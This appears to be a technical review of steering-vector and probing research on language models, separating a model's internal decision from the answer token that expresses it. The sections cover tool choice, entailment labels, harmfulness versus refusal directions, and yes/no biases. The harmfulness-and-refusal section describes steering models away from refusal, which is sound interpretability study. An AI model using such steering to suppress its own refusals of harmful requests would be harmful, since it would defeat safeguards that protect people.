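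| Fails | Fails | The effect needs both parts together, or the researcher chose the wrong tokens |

In the toy model, the mixed vectors $(1,2,0)$ and $(3,1,0)$ each raised the Yes-minus-No gap by 10 in the ordinary format. Removing their components along the token direction leaves $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, which raise the gap by 8 and 4, or 80% and 40% of the original effect. Restoring the original lengths changes these increases in the gap to 8.9 and 12.6, so the second vector, which lay mostly along the token direction, now seems to work better without its token part. Restoring the length makes little difference when the token part is small, since at a cosine of 0.2 the remainder has 98% of the original length. When the token part is larger, researchers should report the result at both lengths.

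The test also can't tell the two kinds of direction apart at the last layer, because any choice between fixed answer tokens must by then have become a difference between their logits. If we add the decision direction $(0,1,0)$ before the toy model's layer, the state after the layer changes by $(2,1,0)$, and only the 2 affects the answer. Removing the token part after the layer therefore eliminates the effect, even though it came from a decision direction. If steering fails at the last layer, this confirms that the removal was thorough, but only results from earlier layers are evidence about what the vector carries.

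### Switching between tools

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* applied this test to the choice among 15 tools. Each prompt listed the tools, gave a request such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" and began the answer so that the next word had to be a tool's name. For each tool, the paper averaged the state at the last prompt token over two or three requests. It then subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a steering vector, scaled the vector by 0.7, and added it once, at the last prompt token.

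Fifteen tools give 210 ordered pairs. Across eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of the pairs, on requests not used to compute the vectors. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1%. Because each request and each tool appears in many pairs, resampling both gives an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way.

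These rates come from steering at the last layer, so they don't show that the vectors do more than promote a name. In the paper, the evidence that they do comes from steering three models at eight depths. The table gives the number of pairs switched, out of 210, at three of those depths. For these runs, every name in the tool list began with a different token. The token direction is the difference between the rows for the two tools' first tokens.

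| Model | Depth | Steering vector | Token part removed | Token direction alone | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 170 | 101 | 203 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69% | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80% | 183 | 147 | 175 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
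| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 160 | 130 | 197 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

The shallowest depth shown for each model is its *peak layer*, where the steering vector had its largest lead over the token direction. Removing the vector's token part there preserved 84–95% of its switches. The token direction overtook the vector at about 70% of the depth in Gemma and Llama and at 91% in Qwen. The token direction's perfect score at the last layer is expected, because the boundary there is perpendicular to it.

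In Gemma at 70% depth, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.15 with the token direction, so the token direction accounted for about 2% of the vector's squared length. Removing that component eliminated 41% of the switches. In Qwen at 80% depth, the token direction alone did almost as well as the steering vector, yet the vector still produced 80% of its switches with the token direction removed. The token direction's ability to switch an answer therefore doesn't prove that the steering vector relies on it.

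A stricter version, run on the original tool list, removed the token directions of all fifteen tools. At the peak layers, 92–100% of the switches remained (91 of 91 in Gemma, 112 of 122 in Qwen and 52 of 54 in Llama). At the last layer, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched.

A smaller test on 30 pairs suggests why all the tools' rows matter. At the last layer, vectors with only the target tool's row removed still switched 30% of the pairs in Gemma and 20% in Llama, while vectors with all fifteen rows removed switched none. A vector without the target's row can still lower the original tool's logit, sometimes enough for the model to choose the target. Raising the target's logit and lowering the original tool's may also work much less well separately than together. In another run, the complete vector switched 97% of Gemma's pairs, but its component along the target's row switched none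 at its natural length, and the remainder switched 17%.

The peak layers were chosen using the same requests on which they were evaluated, which favours the steering vector. Further runs kept those layers but tested on held-out requests. In these runs, the steering vector switched 36 to 108 pairs, against 0 to 33 for the target's token direction, and switched more in every comparison. Its lead is therefore unlikely to be due to how the layers were chosen, although the same fifteen tools were used throughout and the search for the best layer was not repeated.

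The logit-bias control is less informative, because a large enough bias is certain to change the first token. A bias of 20, which multiplies the target's odds by 485 million, switched 23% of 30 pairs in Gemma and 67% in Qwen, while steering switched 80% and 93%. The bias's lower rates show how much more probable the original tool was, so they aren't evidence that steering can do something a bias can't.

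### Names that begin with the same token

At the last layer, steering changes only the first token of the tool's name. The model writes the rest from states that steering has not altered. Four names on the original list, including `get_weather` and `get_news`, begin with "get". Steering a weather request toward `get_news` therefore promotes a token that the model was going to write anyway, and the model then finishes the name as `get_weather`.

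This limits the maximum success rate to 165 of the 210 pairs. Steering can reach each of the eleven other tools from all 14 alternatives, which gives 154 pairs. From each of those eleven, it can also reach at most one "get" tool, which adds 11. The eight models reached 72–99% of this maximum. With 150 tools on the list, three models wrote the full target name in only 20–25% of trials, and at least 90% of the failures began with the target's first word.

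The same limit affects a result on ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces. The paper tested three interfaces in each of five domains, and the interfaces within a domain shared a first token. Steering never switched between interfaces in the same domain, so the paper concludes that the vector encodes the domain but not the specific interface. That conclusion is too strong, because a last-layer vector that did encode the specific interface would also have failed to switch between them. Steering at a middle layer could in principle avoid this limit, since later tokens can attend to the altered state.

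The arguments that follow the tool name are also weak evidence of a considered change of plan. After steering, Gemma's arguments fitted the new tool in 70% of cases. For example, after a switch from weather to search, it wrote "weather in Tokyo" as the search query. But its arguments fitted just as often when the target tool's name was simply written into the prompt. Qwen's figures were 23% for steering and 27% for the written name.

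### Patching along the steering direction

Steering may push a model into states that it never reaches by itself, so the paper also tested whether the models' own states differ along the steering direction. It took two requests for different tools, computed the difference between their last-prompt-token states, and added this difference to the first request's run. It then compared this patch with three others, which added only the difference's component along the steering direction, only the remainder, or a random vector of the same length as that component. For each patch, the paper measured how much of the logit gap between the two tools' first tokens it closed.

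Across five models, the full patch closed at least a fifth of the gap at 29 layers. At those layers, the component along the steering direction had 30–84% of the full patch's effect, and the remainder had 17–49%. The component made up 46–86% of the difference's length, so it should have a substantial effect. Per unit of length, it had a larger effect than the remainder at all 29 layers. The effect was at least 1.5 times as large at 23 of them, but less than 10% larger at two.

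The steering direction therefore captures some, but far from all, of what distinguishes one request from another. The patched component still included its token part, and the experiment measured a gap between tokens, so these results can't separate the model's choice from the token that names it. The evidence for that distinction comes from the removal test.

### A vector that forces a label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report a contrasting case in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reason in writing about whether a statement followed from a premise, then give the label "entailment" or "contradiction". The model almost always chose "entailment" and mislabelled all 4,957 contradictions in one test set. At layer 13 of 16, they took the difference in mean activations between contradictions the model labelled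 correctly after seeing examples and those it mislabelled. The correct answers all ended in "contradiction" and the wrong ones in "entailment", so the vector necessarily contained the difference between the two words.

Steering only on contradictions brought accuracy to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos then steered on kinds of problem the model already handled well, such as inferring from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and every error was a false "contradiction". They conclude that the vector overrides the label rather than repairing the reasoning. The drop is good evidence against a repair, but it doesn't show whether the vector is a token direction or a decision direction. A vector that made the model judge statements to be contradictory would also produce false contradictions when applied to every problem.

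Steering only at the label token reproduced the whole effect, while steering only during the preceding reasoning corrected no answers. Yuan and Vlachos don't name the model for this test, but the context points to the same Llama model and layer. The result shows that the vector didn't work by changing the written reasoning. The vector may still have done more than promote a word, because a decision direction could also take effect just before the answer, where the tool vectors acted.

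Yuan and Vlachos also ran a logit-bias control, using a bias of 3 to match the shift the vector caused. The bias and the vector gave identical accuracies on three other reasoning tests. This match is not very informative, because steering made Llama answer "contradiction" every time, and any method that always gives that answer must score the same. When the models sampled their answers at random, the two methods' outputs still agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was at least 0.94).

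The reported results for weaker steering are inconsistent. According to the text, no strength restored contradictions without ruining entailments, but a table shows 100% accuracy on the original task at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. Even if the table covers both kinds of problem, a constant push toward one token could explain that accuracy. Suppose "entailment" leads by 5 logits on true entailments and by 1 on contradictions. Shifting the gap by 3 toward "contradiction" makes the leads 2 and −2, so the model gets both right.

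A label push is the most likely explanation, but Yuan and Vlachos report neither the vector's cosine with the label rows nor a test with the token part removed. Depth may explain the contrast with the tool vectors. Layer 13 of 16 is about 81% of the way through the model. At that depth in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the token part from the tool vectors eliminated 58% of their switches. The only earlier layer they report steering is layer 2, where the vector corrected some answers but made thousands of others wrong. A vector from the middle of the model might behave differently.

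### Which layers respond

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of layer changes the effect of steering on a different decision, whether to call a tool at all. They sorted prompts by how likely Qwen3-4B was to begin its reply with the token that opens a tool call, and subtracted the average state of the least likely group from that of the most likely group. They then added this vector at each layer in turn and measured the change in the tool-call token's log-probability.

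Before layer 7, the change was always below 2 (in natural-log units). The effect was strongest and most regular at layers 21 to 24 of 36. The peak for choosing between tools in a related Qwen model was similar, at layer 24. In later layers the effect stayed large but became erratic. At layer 27, doubling the strength of a suppressing vector reduced its effect from 11.6 to 3.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model makes the decision in the middle-to-late layers, and that steering after those layers acts increasingly on the output.

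The map alone can't establish this, because the same token was used to define the two groups of prompts and to measure the result. The vector also suppressed calls to six tools that were not used to build it, but calls to all tools start with the same token, so a vector that only lowered that token's score would suppress them just as well.

The distribution of the new calls is better evidence that the vector did more than add a constant logit bias. Without steering, the average log-probability of opening a search call was nearly the same for questions about famous and obscure subjects. Steering then induced calls mainly on the obscure ones, which the model was less likely to answer correctly from memory. A constant bias would have raised the log-odds equally for both groups, so the vector probably had some other effect too, although the groups could have similar averages and still differ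 in how much individual questions vary.

Trained vectors also act differently at different depths. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at a time to make a model better at mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Its cosine with the row for "To" was 0.37, compared with about 0.08 expected by chance for the nearest token. The vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the reply.

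Sinii and colleagues tested this explanation by dropping the vector and appending "To" to each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B the corresponding word was "Step", but the vector's alignment with any token was much weaker (0.12 at most), and the gain was also much smaller.

Vectors from other layers changed the final state in a different direction from the last-layer vector. In the Qwen model, their average changes had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another but only about 0.21 with the change from the last-layer vector. Sinii and colleagues added the second-to-last layer's vector after the final block instead of before it, which kept the vector's direct effect on every logit but prevented the block from processing it. Accuracy fell to roughly what the last-layer vector achieved, so the rest of the gain depended on the block,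 mostly on its feed-forward part.

Bypassing the later layers in this way complements the removal test and needs no list of tokens. But an effect that depends on later layers can still be a bias toward certain words. When Sinii and colleagues passed the vector through the feed-forward part, the model became more likely to write "To", used "calculations" instead of "solution", and produced more line breaks and code comments.

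### Removing other shortcuts

The same subtraction works for any rival explanation that a researcher can express as a direction. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in two gambling tasks. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over, and each card could bring a gain or a loss. Some of the steering vectors came from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", so steering with them could make a model prefer large numbers whatever the numbers stand for.

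Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for shortcuts of this kind and subtracted the instruction vectors' components along them. The vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18–47%). When the researchers instead removed directions that changed what the models said about their own risk-taking, the effects on behaviour remained almost intact. Removing directions that changed behaviour likewise left the effects on what the models said almost intact (92–102% in both cases). Removing several directions therefore doesn't in itself explain the loss.

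The remaining 32% probably understates how much of the vectors' effect was related to risk. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that removing a preference for large numbers also removes part of the choice, because taking more risk in these tasks means choosing a larger number. With output tokens, this problem is less severe at middle layers, where the token component of a steering vector tends to be small.

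### What removal leaves in place

Removal covers only the tokens that the researcher chose, so a refusal vector may still promote "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". Including more tokens helps up to a point, but several thousand rows can span nearly the whole residual stream, so removing them could also remove the information about the choice. The tool experiments largely avoided this problem because only fifteen names were valid answers.

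It also covers only the direct effect at the layer where the researcher steers. A later layer can respond to the remainder by adding the token's row back, as it did with $(0,0,1)$ in the extended toy model. The tool vectors may have worked this way at the peak layers. Every tool kept the same name within a test, so its vector could have carried that name in a form that later layers converted into the name's first token.

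Stricter forms of removal don't solve this. Kocielnik and colleagues also removed directions from the model's states at every layer and position, which eliminates components that form after the point of steering. Removing the answer tokens' rows this way would stop the model from expressing any choice between them. Another option is to remove the gradient of the token gap, computed through the later layers. In the toy model's ordinary format this gradient is $(2,4,0)$. Removing it turns the decision direction $(0,1,0)$ into $(-0.4,0.2,0)$ and the token direction $(1,0,0)$ into $(0.8,-0.4,0)$, and neither result changes the gap. Telling the decision direction from the token direction requires changing which word stands for the choice.

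## Changing which token expresses the decision

Changing the answer format can rule out a vector that later layers turn back into a particular word, which a removal test can't do. The researcher assigns a different word to the same choice and checks whether the vector tracks the choice or the word.

In the toy model, reversing the format left the decision direction's effect on the margin for complying unchanged and flipped the sign of the token direction's effect. A mixed vector does some of each. If it changes the margin by $c$ through the choice and by $t$ through the word, its effects are

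$$\Delta m_{\text{ordinary}}=c+t,\qquad \Delta m_{\text{reversed}}=c-t .$$

Half the sum therefore gives $c$, and half the difference gives $t$. The vector $(1,2,0)$ had effects of 10 and 6, so $c=8$ and $t=2$. The vector $(3,1,0)$ had effects of 10 and −2, so $c=4$ and $t=6$. The calculation assumes that switching formats changes only the sign of $t$, which can only be roughly true in a real model.

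Replacing the answer words is a different test from reversing their meanings. A vector that only promotes "Yes" should not affect the choice between "A" and "B" when those are the permitted answers, whichever letter stands for agreement. Only redefining "Yes" to mean the opposite choice reverses the sign of its effect on the decision.

### One direction, many formats

Jang and colleagues distinguish a model's judgment from the verdict that expresses it, and they applied one direction to a range of formats. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, then gave a verdict on whether each answer was correct. For fourteen combinations of model and dataset, the researchers took the final-layer state just before the verdict, standardised its coordinates, and computed the difference in means between correct and incorrect answers. They labelled the answers using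 the answer keys, not the models' verdicts.

They computed the direction with Yes/No answers and applied it unchanged to the other formats. The table gives the average AUROC against the answer keys. The last column shows the results of a correction explained below.

| Format | Model's verdict | Yes/No direction | Direction refitted to the format | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" means correct | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
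| "A" means correct | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.808 |
| "B" means correct | 0.726 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| Whole sentence | – | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.809 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.803 | 0.787 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.805 | 0.781 |
| "Is it incorrect?" (Yes/No) | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.805 | 0.802 |

Using new symbols for the verdict made little difference. The sentence format is the best evidence that the direction represents more than the next word. The two permitted sentences, one calling the answer correct and the other incorrect, share their first four tokens. The state was taken before the first of these tokens, so the next word was the same for both verdicts.

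Jang and colleagues also computed separate directions at earlier positions. The AUROC was 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer, 0.812 after the question but before the answer format, and 0.818 just before the verdict. The judgment was therefore almost as readable before the prompt specified which words to use as it was just before the verdict. This is weaker evidence than the result from the sentence format, because "Yes" and "No" are already the natural answers to "Is the proposed answer correct?"

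The large drops occurred when "No" or "False" meant correct, and when the question was whether the answer was incorrect. A direction that represented only the judgment would have stayed at about 0.8, while one that represented only the upcoming word would have fallen below 0.5 if the model followed the new instruction.

Two cases from the incorrect-answer question show the effect of that condition. Qwen2.5-14B handled the question well on TriviaQA. The AUROC of its verdicts barely changed (0.855 to 0.853), but the direction's AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.174. Qwen2.5-7B handled the question badly. The AUROC of its verdicts fell from 0.838 to 0.432, while the direction's fell only to 0.684. Across the fourteen combinations, the direction generally lost more accuracy where the model more often produced the right word (rank correlation 0.62). The final-layer direction therefore contains a large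 token component, as expected so close to the output.

The direction computed halfway through the models was almost unaffected by the format. It scored 0.786 when "Yes" meant correct, 0.781 when "No" did, and 0.783 for the incorrect-answer question. At three quarters of the depth, the scores were 0.818, 0.756 and 0.756, and at nine tenths they were 0.813, 0.648 and 0.632.

### Steering toward "correct"

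The steering results also depend on depth. Jang and colleagues computed the Yes/No direction at three quarters of the models' depth and added it there in units of one standard deviation of the states along it. Each unit moved the logit gap toward the answer meaning "correct" by 2.39 logits when that answer was "Yes", 1.30 when it was "A" and 0.46 when it was "B". The effect was positive in all fourteen combinations for "Yes" and "A", and in thirteen for "B". Random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels moved the gap by at most 0.005 logits.

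If the vector had only promoted "Yes", it would have had no effect on the letters. If it had carried only the judgment, and the model had expressed the judgment equally well with either letter, the two letter formats would have given equal effects. The sum and difference from the toy model give a rough division between judgment and letter (the last two columns are arithmetic on the reported effects):

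| Depth | "A" means correct | "B" means correct | Toward "correct" ($c$) | Toward "A" ($t$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 1.30 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

At nine tenths of the model's depth, the effect when "B" meant correct was −0.16, so steering toward "correct" slightly favoured "A", which meant incorrect. In the formula, the push toward the letter had become larger than the push toward the judgment.

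Surprisingly, a direction built from "Yes" and "No" favours "A". This may be because "A" usually stands for the positive option, so later layers turn a state prepared for "Yes" into one that favours "A". The models were also slightly worse at using "B" to mean "correct", which would reduce the effect of even a direction that encoded only the decision. But this difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the two formats gave similar effects at half depth.

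Jang and colleagues take the positive effects as evidence that the direction changes the verdict as well as predicting it. They attribute the later sign change to depth and conclude that the effect occurs in the intermediate layers. Their conclusion is compatible with a token component that grows with depth, since they also find that expression starts to disrupt the readable judgment only in later layers.

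The change in behaviour was small. Going from a dose of −1 to +1 raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points for Yes/No, 4.3 when "A" meant correct and 2.7 when "B" did. Steering was not tested with "No" meaning correct, which would have directly reversed the words used to build the vector.

### Removing what changes with the instruction

The correction in the table's last column removes the token component without needing a list of tokens. Jang and colleagues took the same input under two instructions and subtracted one state from the other. They centred these differences across inputs and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which they varied most. These directions, usually about eight, form the *expression subspace*. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $E$, the corrected version of a direction $w$ is

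$$w_{\text{iso}}=(I-EE^{\top})\,w .$$

Jang and colleagues call the value read along $w_{\text{iso}}$ the *isolated judgment*.

The toy model shows why this can work. Suppose the token coordinate is $+1$ before "Yes" and $-1$ before "No". For an answer judged correct, reversing the format changes the coordinate from $+1$ to $-1$, so the original value minus the reversed value is $2$. For an answer judged incorrect, this difference is $-2$. The choice coordinate is the same under both formats, so the subtraction removes it. Centring removes differences that are the same for every input, such as the effect of a longer instruction, but leaves the difference in the token coordinate because it depends on the judgment.

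This also explains why a simpler correction failed. Erasing the information about which instruction the model had received left the AUROC at 0.689 when "No" meant correct, compared with a median of 0.690 without correction. Erasure targets what all inputs under an instruction have in common, but the disruption comes from a coordinate whose relation to the judgment reverses.

About half of the squared length of the Yes/No direction lay in the expression subspace. Removing that half preserved accuracy in the original format and restored most of it in the reversed ones. Jang and colleagues estimated the subspace without benchmark labels, the formats in which "No", "False" or "0" meant correct, or the question about incorrect answers. They did use negated questions from two other tasks, judging whether one statement follows from another and whether a reply is safe. Three directions from those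 questions accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When they reversed the roles and tested on negated versions of these two tasks, the correction again restored most of the accuracy. For the safety questions, the AUROC was 0.480 before the correction and 0.891 after it. For the entailment questions, it was 0.504 before and 0.827 after.

Jang and colleagues then computed the direction from the models' own Yes/No verdicts instead of the answer keys. In some cases, a model judged an answer correct when asked whether it was correct, but expressed the opposite judgment when asked whether it was incorrect. In those cases, this corrected direction still predicted the original verdict when read under the second question, with an AUROC of 0.953. They conclude that the model retained its judgment but failed to express it.

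The conclusion is plausible, but the corrected direction poorly predicted the model's answers to the second question (median AUROC 0.675, and as low as 0.16 in one combination). The result shows that a stable judgment is readable, but not that the model uses it in every format. Jang and colleagues steered only with the uncorrected direction and left separate interventions on judgment and expression to future work.

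### Harmfulness and refusal

Refusal is a harder case because it involves more than one choice. Arditi and colleagues could control refusal with a single direction. They derived it from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so it could represent the judgment that a request is harmful, the decision to decline, or the words used to decline.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, computed two directions at different token positions. The harmfulness direction, taken at the last token of the user's request, is the average state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction, taken at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn, is the average state for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones. Both contrasts used mostly the same requests, so the main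 difference between the directions is the token position. In Llama 2 Chat 7B, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was around 0.1.

The model's mistakes helped to show what each position encodes. When the model accepted harmful requests, its states at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its states at the end of the prompt resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Without the closing markers, refusal of harmful requests also fell, from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 Instruct 8B, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

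On ordinary harmless requests, both directions caused refusals. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals on 94% of requests at its best layer, and the refusal direction caused them on 100%. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in the other two models.

To separate the directions, Zhao and colleagues designed a *reply inversion task*. After the request, the prompt asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful now calls for a word that usually begins a helpful reply. The main pattern was as follows:

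| Request | Steering | Usual effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Toward harmfulness | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Toward refusal | Stays "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | Tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Stays "Certainly" |

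Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2 and a similar one in Llama 3. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to track the judgment even when the words expressing it change. A vector that only promoted refusal words would not produce "Certainly". A vector for general agreement could, but it probably would not make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests.

A further test on Qwen2 suggests there may be several harmfulness directions. The test used requests about hate, harassment or violence, and measured how often steering away from harmfulness produced "No". At the best layer, the direction computed from the same category of requests and the direction for adult content both succeeded in 100% of cases. The direction for political campaigning succeeded in only 32%, and a direction averaged over all categories in 52%. The refusal directions for different categories were much more alike than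 the harmfulness directions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mainly encodes surface-level signals, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two directions differ. The inversion task asks the model to judge whether the request is harmful instead of choosing whether to help. A direction that controls whether the model declines need not affect that judgment. The corresponding test for refusal would keep the original choice and reverse the words that express it, for example by asking the model to answer "Certainly" if it declines to help and "No" if it will help.

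Zhao and colleagues also added the harmfulness direction only before the inversion question, but added the refusal direction at every input token, including those just before the answer. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when they added it only to the request. A vector added right before the answer is more likely to directly raise the probability of "No", so the difference in position could account for part of the contrast.

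### Habits with answer words

Models also favour some answer words without steering, and this can affect the result of a format test. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room, was a wise choice. They used a fixed rule to score how much the tool would help in each case, from −3 to 3. They then estimated each model's threshold, the score at which it would say "Yes" half the time. A threshold above zero means that the model recommends the tool less often than the rule does.

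A high threshold can come from reluctance to act or from a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues separated the two by also asking questions such as whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. As in the toy model, half the sum of the thresholds from the two kinds of question gives the model's threshold for acting, and half the difference gives its preference for "No". In three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, the preference for "No" raised the ordinary threshold by 3 to 4 points, and the threshold for acting was within a point of zero. The other twelve models they tested this way were still reluctant to act after the correction.

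Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used a larger version of this design to test ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on moral dilemmas. Huang asked whether the model approved of an action or opposed it, varied the order of the options, and sometimes replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". Huang measured each bias on a scale from −1 to 1.

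Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting seemed nearly unbiased, at −0.08. But with neutral labels, it preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether that verdict was "approve" or "oppose" and whichever label stood for it. Huang calls this *verdict attachment*. The same preference appeared with four other sets of labels. The estimate assumes that approving and opposing are exact opposites, and comes from at most eighteen dilemmas.

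These biases were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it strongly favored one option. A format test on clear-cut prompts could therefore miss a token effect because the model is too far from the decision boundary for a small bias to be detectable.

Reversing a question can also make the answer hard to score. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, put moral questions to eight models in six languages, including negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" A reply that starts with "No" can mean either that it was wrong or that it wasn't. They scored each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening word and once by having another language model read the whole sentence. The two scores differed for 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

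The sentences were a better measure than their opening words. Across stories, scores from sentences that had to begin with "yes" or "no" had a median correlation of 0.94 with scores from free sentences, even for negative questions. Scores from the opening words correlated at only 0.67 with scores from the sentences they began. On ordinary questions, all 48 combinations of model and language favoured "no", by 11 percentage points on average. Huang and colleagues conclude that a "yes" can't be scored without knowing which proposition the model uses it to affirm.

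### Ruling out a general "agree" direction

Verdict attachment suggests another explanation for a direction that survives a change of words. It may make the model agree with whatever the question proposes. If "No" means that an answer is correct, a direction for agreeing will raise "No", just as a direction for judging the answer correct would. To separate them, the researcher has to reverse the question as well as the code. The table gives the predicted effect on the margin for judging the answer correct:

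| Question and code | "Yes" direction | "Agree" direction | "Correct" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? "Yes" if so | + | + | + |
| Is it correct? "No" if so | − | + | + |
| Is it incorrect? "Yes" if so | − | − | + |
| Is it incorrect? "No" if so | + | − | + |

Reversing only the question is not enough, because the "Yes" and "agree" directions then have the same signs. With all four effects, $r_1$ to $r_4$ from top to bottom, the three contributions are

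$$\text{correct}=\tfrac{r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4}{4},\quad \text{agree}=\tfrac{r_1+r_2-r_3-r_4}{4},\quad \text{Yes}=\tfrac{r_1-r_2-r_3+r_4}{4}.$$

Jang and colleagues' corrected direction passes this test as a probe, since it scored 0.781 when "No" meant correct and 0.802 when the question asked about incorrect answers. Their steering results are inconclusive. All three formats asked whether the answer was correct, so a vector for agreeing could have produced all the positive effects.

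Testing all four formats does not rule out another explanation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that many apparent concept directions reflect the probability the model already assigns to an answer, counting every way of expressing it. They built a vector from correct minus wrong answers and added it to Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model was already more likely to give, whether correct or wrong.

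A vector that strengthens existing preferences would look like a "correct" direction in every format if the model already leaned toward "correct" on most prompts. Jang and colleagues' steering effects are averages over all questions, so they don't exclude this either. Reporting the effect separately for prompts where the unsteered model leans toward "correct" and prompts where it leans away from it would test this possibility.

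A negative result can mislead too, because models find reversed formats harder. When "No" meant correct in Jang and colleagues' experiment, the AUROC of the verdicts averaged 0.617 across models and was 0.479, about chance, in Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the inversion question to each model because some models ignored it and answered the original request. If a model ignores the reversed format, a direction that represents the decision will still raise "Yes" and look like a direction that only represents the token. Researchers should therefore first check that the model follows the reversed format without steering.

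The new wording may also change the judgment. For instance, asking whether a plan is a mistake may direct attention to its faults. Jang and colleagues partly controlled for this by re-estimating the expression subspace using only prompt pairs on which the model expressed the same judgment. The AUROC when "No" meant correct was unchanged, with a median of 0.772. For the question about incorrect answers, it fell slightly, from 0.805 to 0.784.

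Some other formats don't ask the model to agree or disagree. The prompt can name both options, as in "Is the answer correct or incorrect?", and represent them with unfamiliar symbols that are randomly reassigned for each prompt. It can also ask for a rating on a scale whose direction varies. Or the model can answer in its own words, and another model can classify the reply. Huang found this practical for moral dilemmas. Judges from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of free replies, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

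When the decision is whether to act, the researcher can observe the action itself. Dong and colleagues steered copies of models to be readier to act, then trained the original models to imitate those copies on Yes/No questions. The trained models were also readier to act in tests without a Yes/No answer. In both models they compared, this shift was larger than after training on a copy that merely favoured "Yes".

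## When an intervention gives a false result

Intervening along a direction can change a model's answer, even in a reversed format, when the model does not normally use that direction to reach its answer. The output changes if some later part of the network responds to the direction, even if the model's own states never vary along it.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that activation patching can give a false result when the patch covers only one direction, even though the size of the change comes from a value that the model produced on another prompt.

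### A patch through an unused route

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x,0,x)$ and takes the dot product with the output weights $(0,2,1)$, which gives $x$. The first unit varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so they call it *disconnected*. The second unit has a large output weight but is always zero, so they call it *dormant*. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

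Now patch along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which ignores the third unit. Take the state for $x=1$, which is $(1,0,1)$, and the state for $x'=5$, which is $(5,0,5)$. Their components along the direction are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$. Adding the difference along the direction changes the first state by $(2,2,0)$, to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. In general, the patched state is

$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\;\frac{x'-x}{2},\;x\right),$$

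and the output is $(x'-x)+x=x'$, exactly as if the whole state had come from the other run. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch writes half of it into the dormant unit, which the output weights then double. Steering needs even less. Adding $(0,1,0)$ raises the output by 2, although no input ever moves the second unit.

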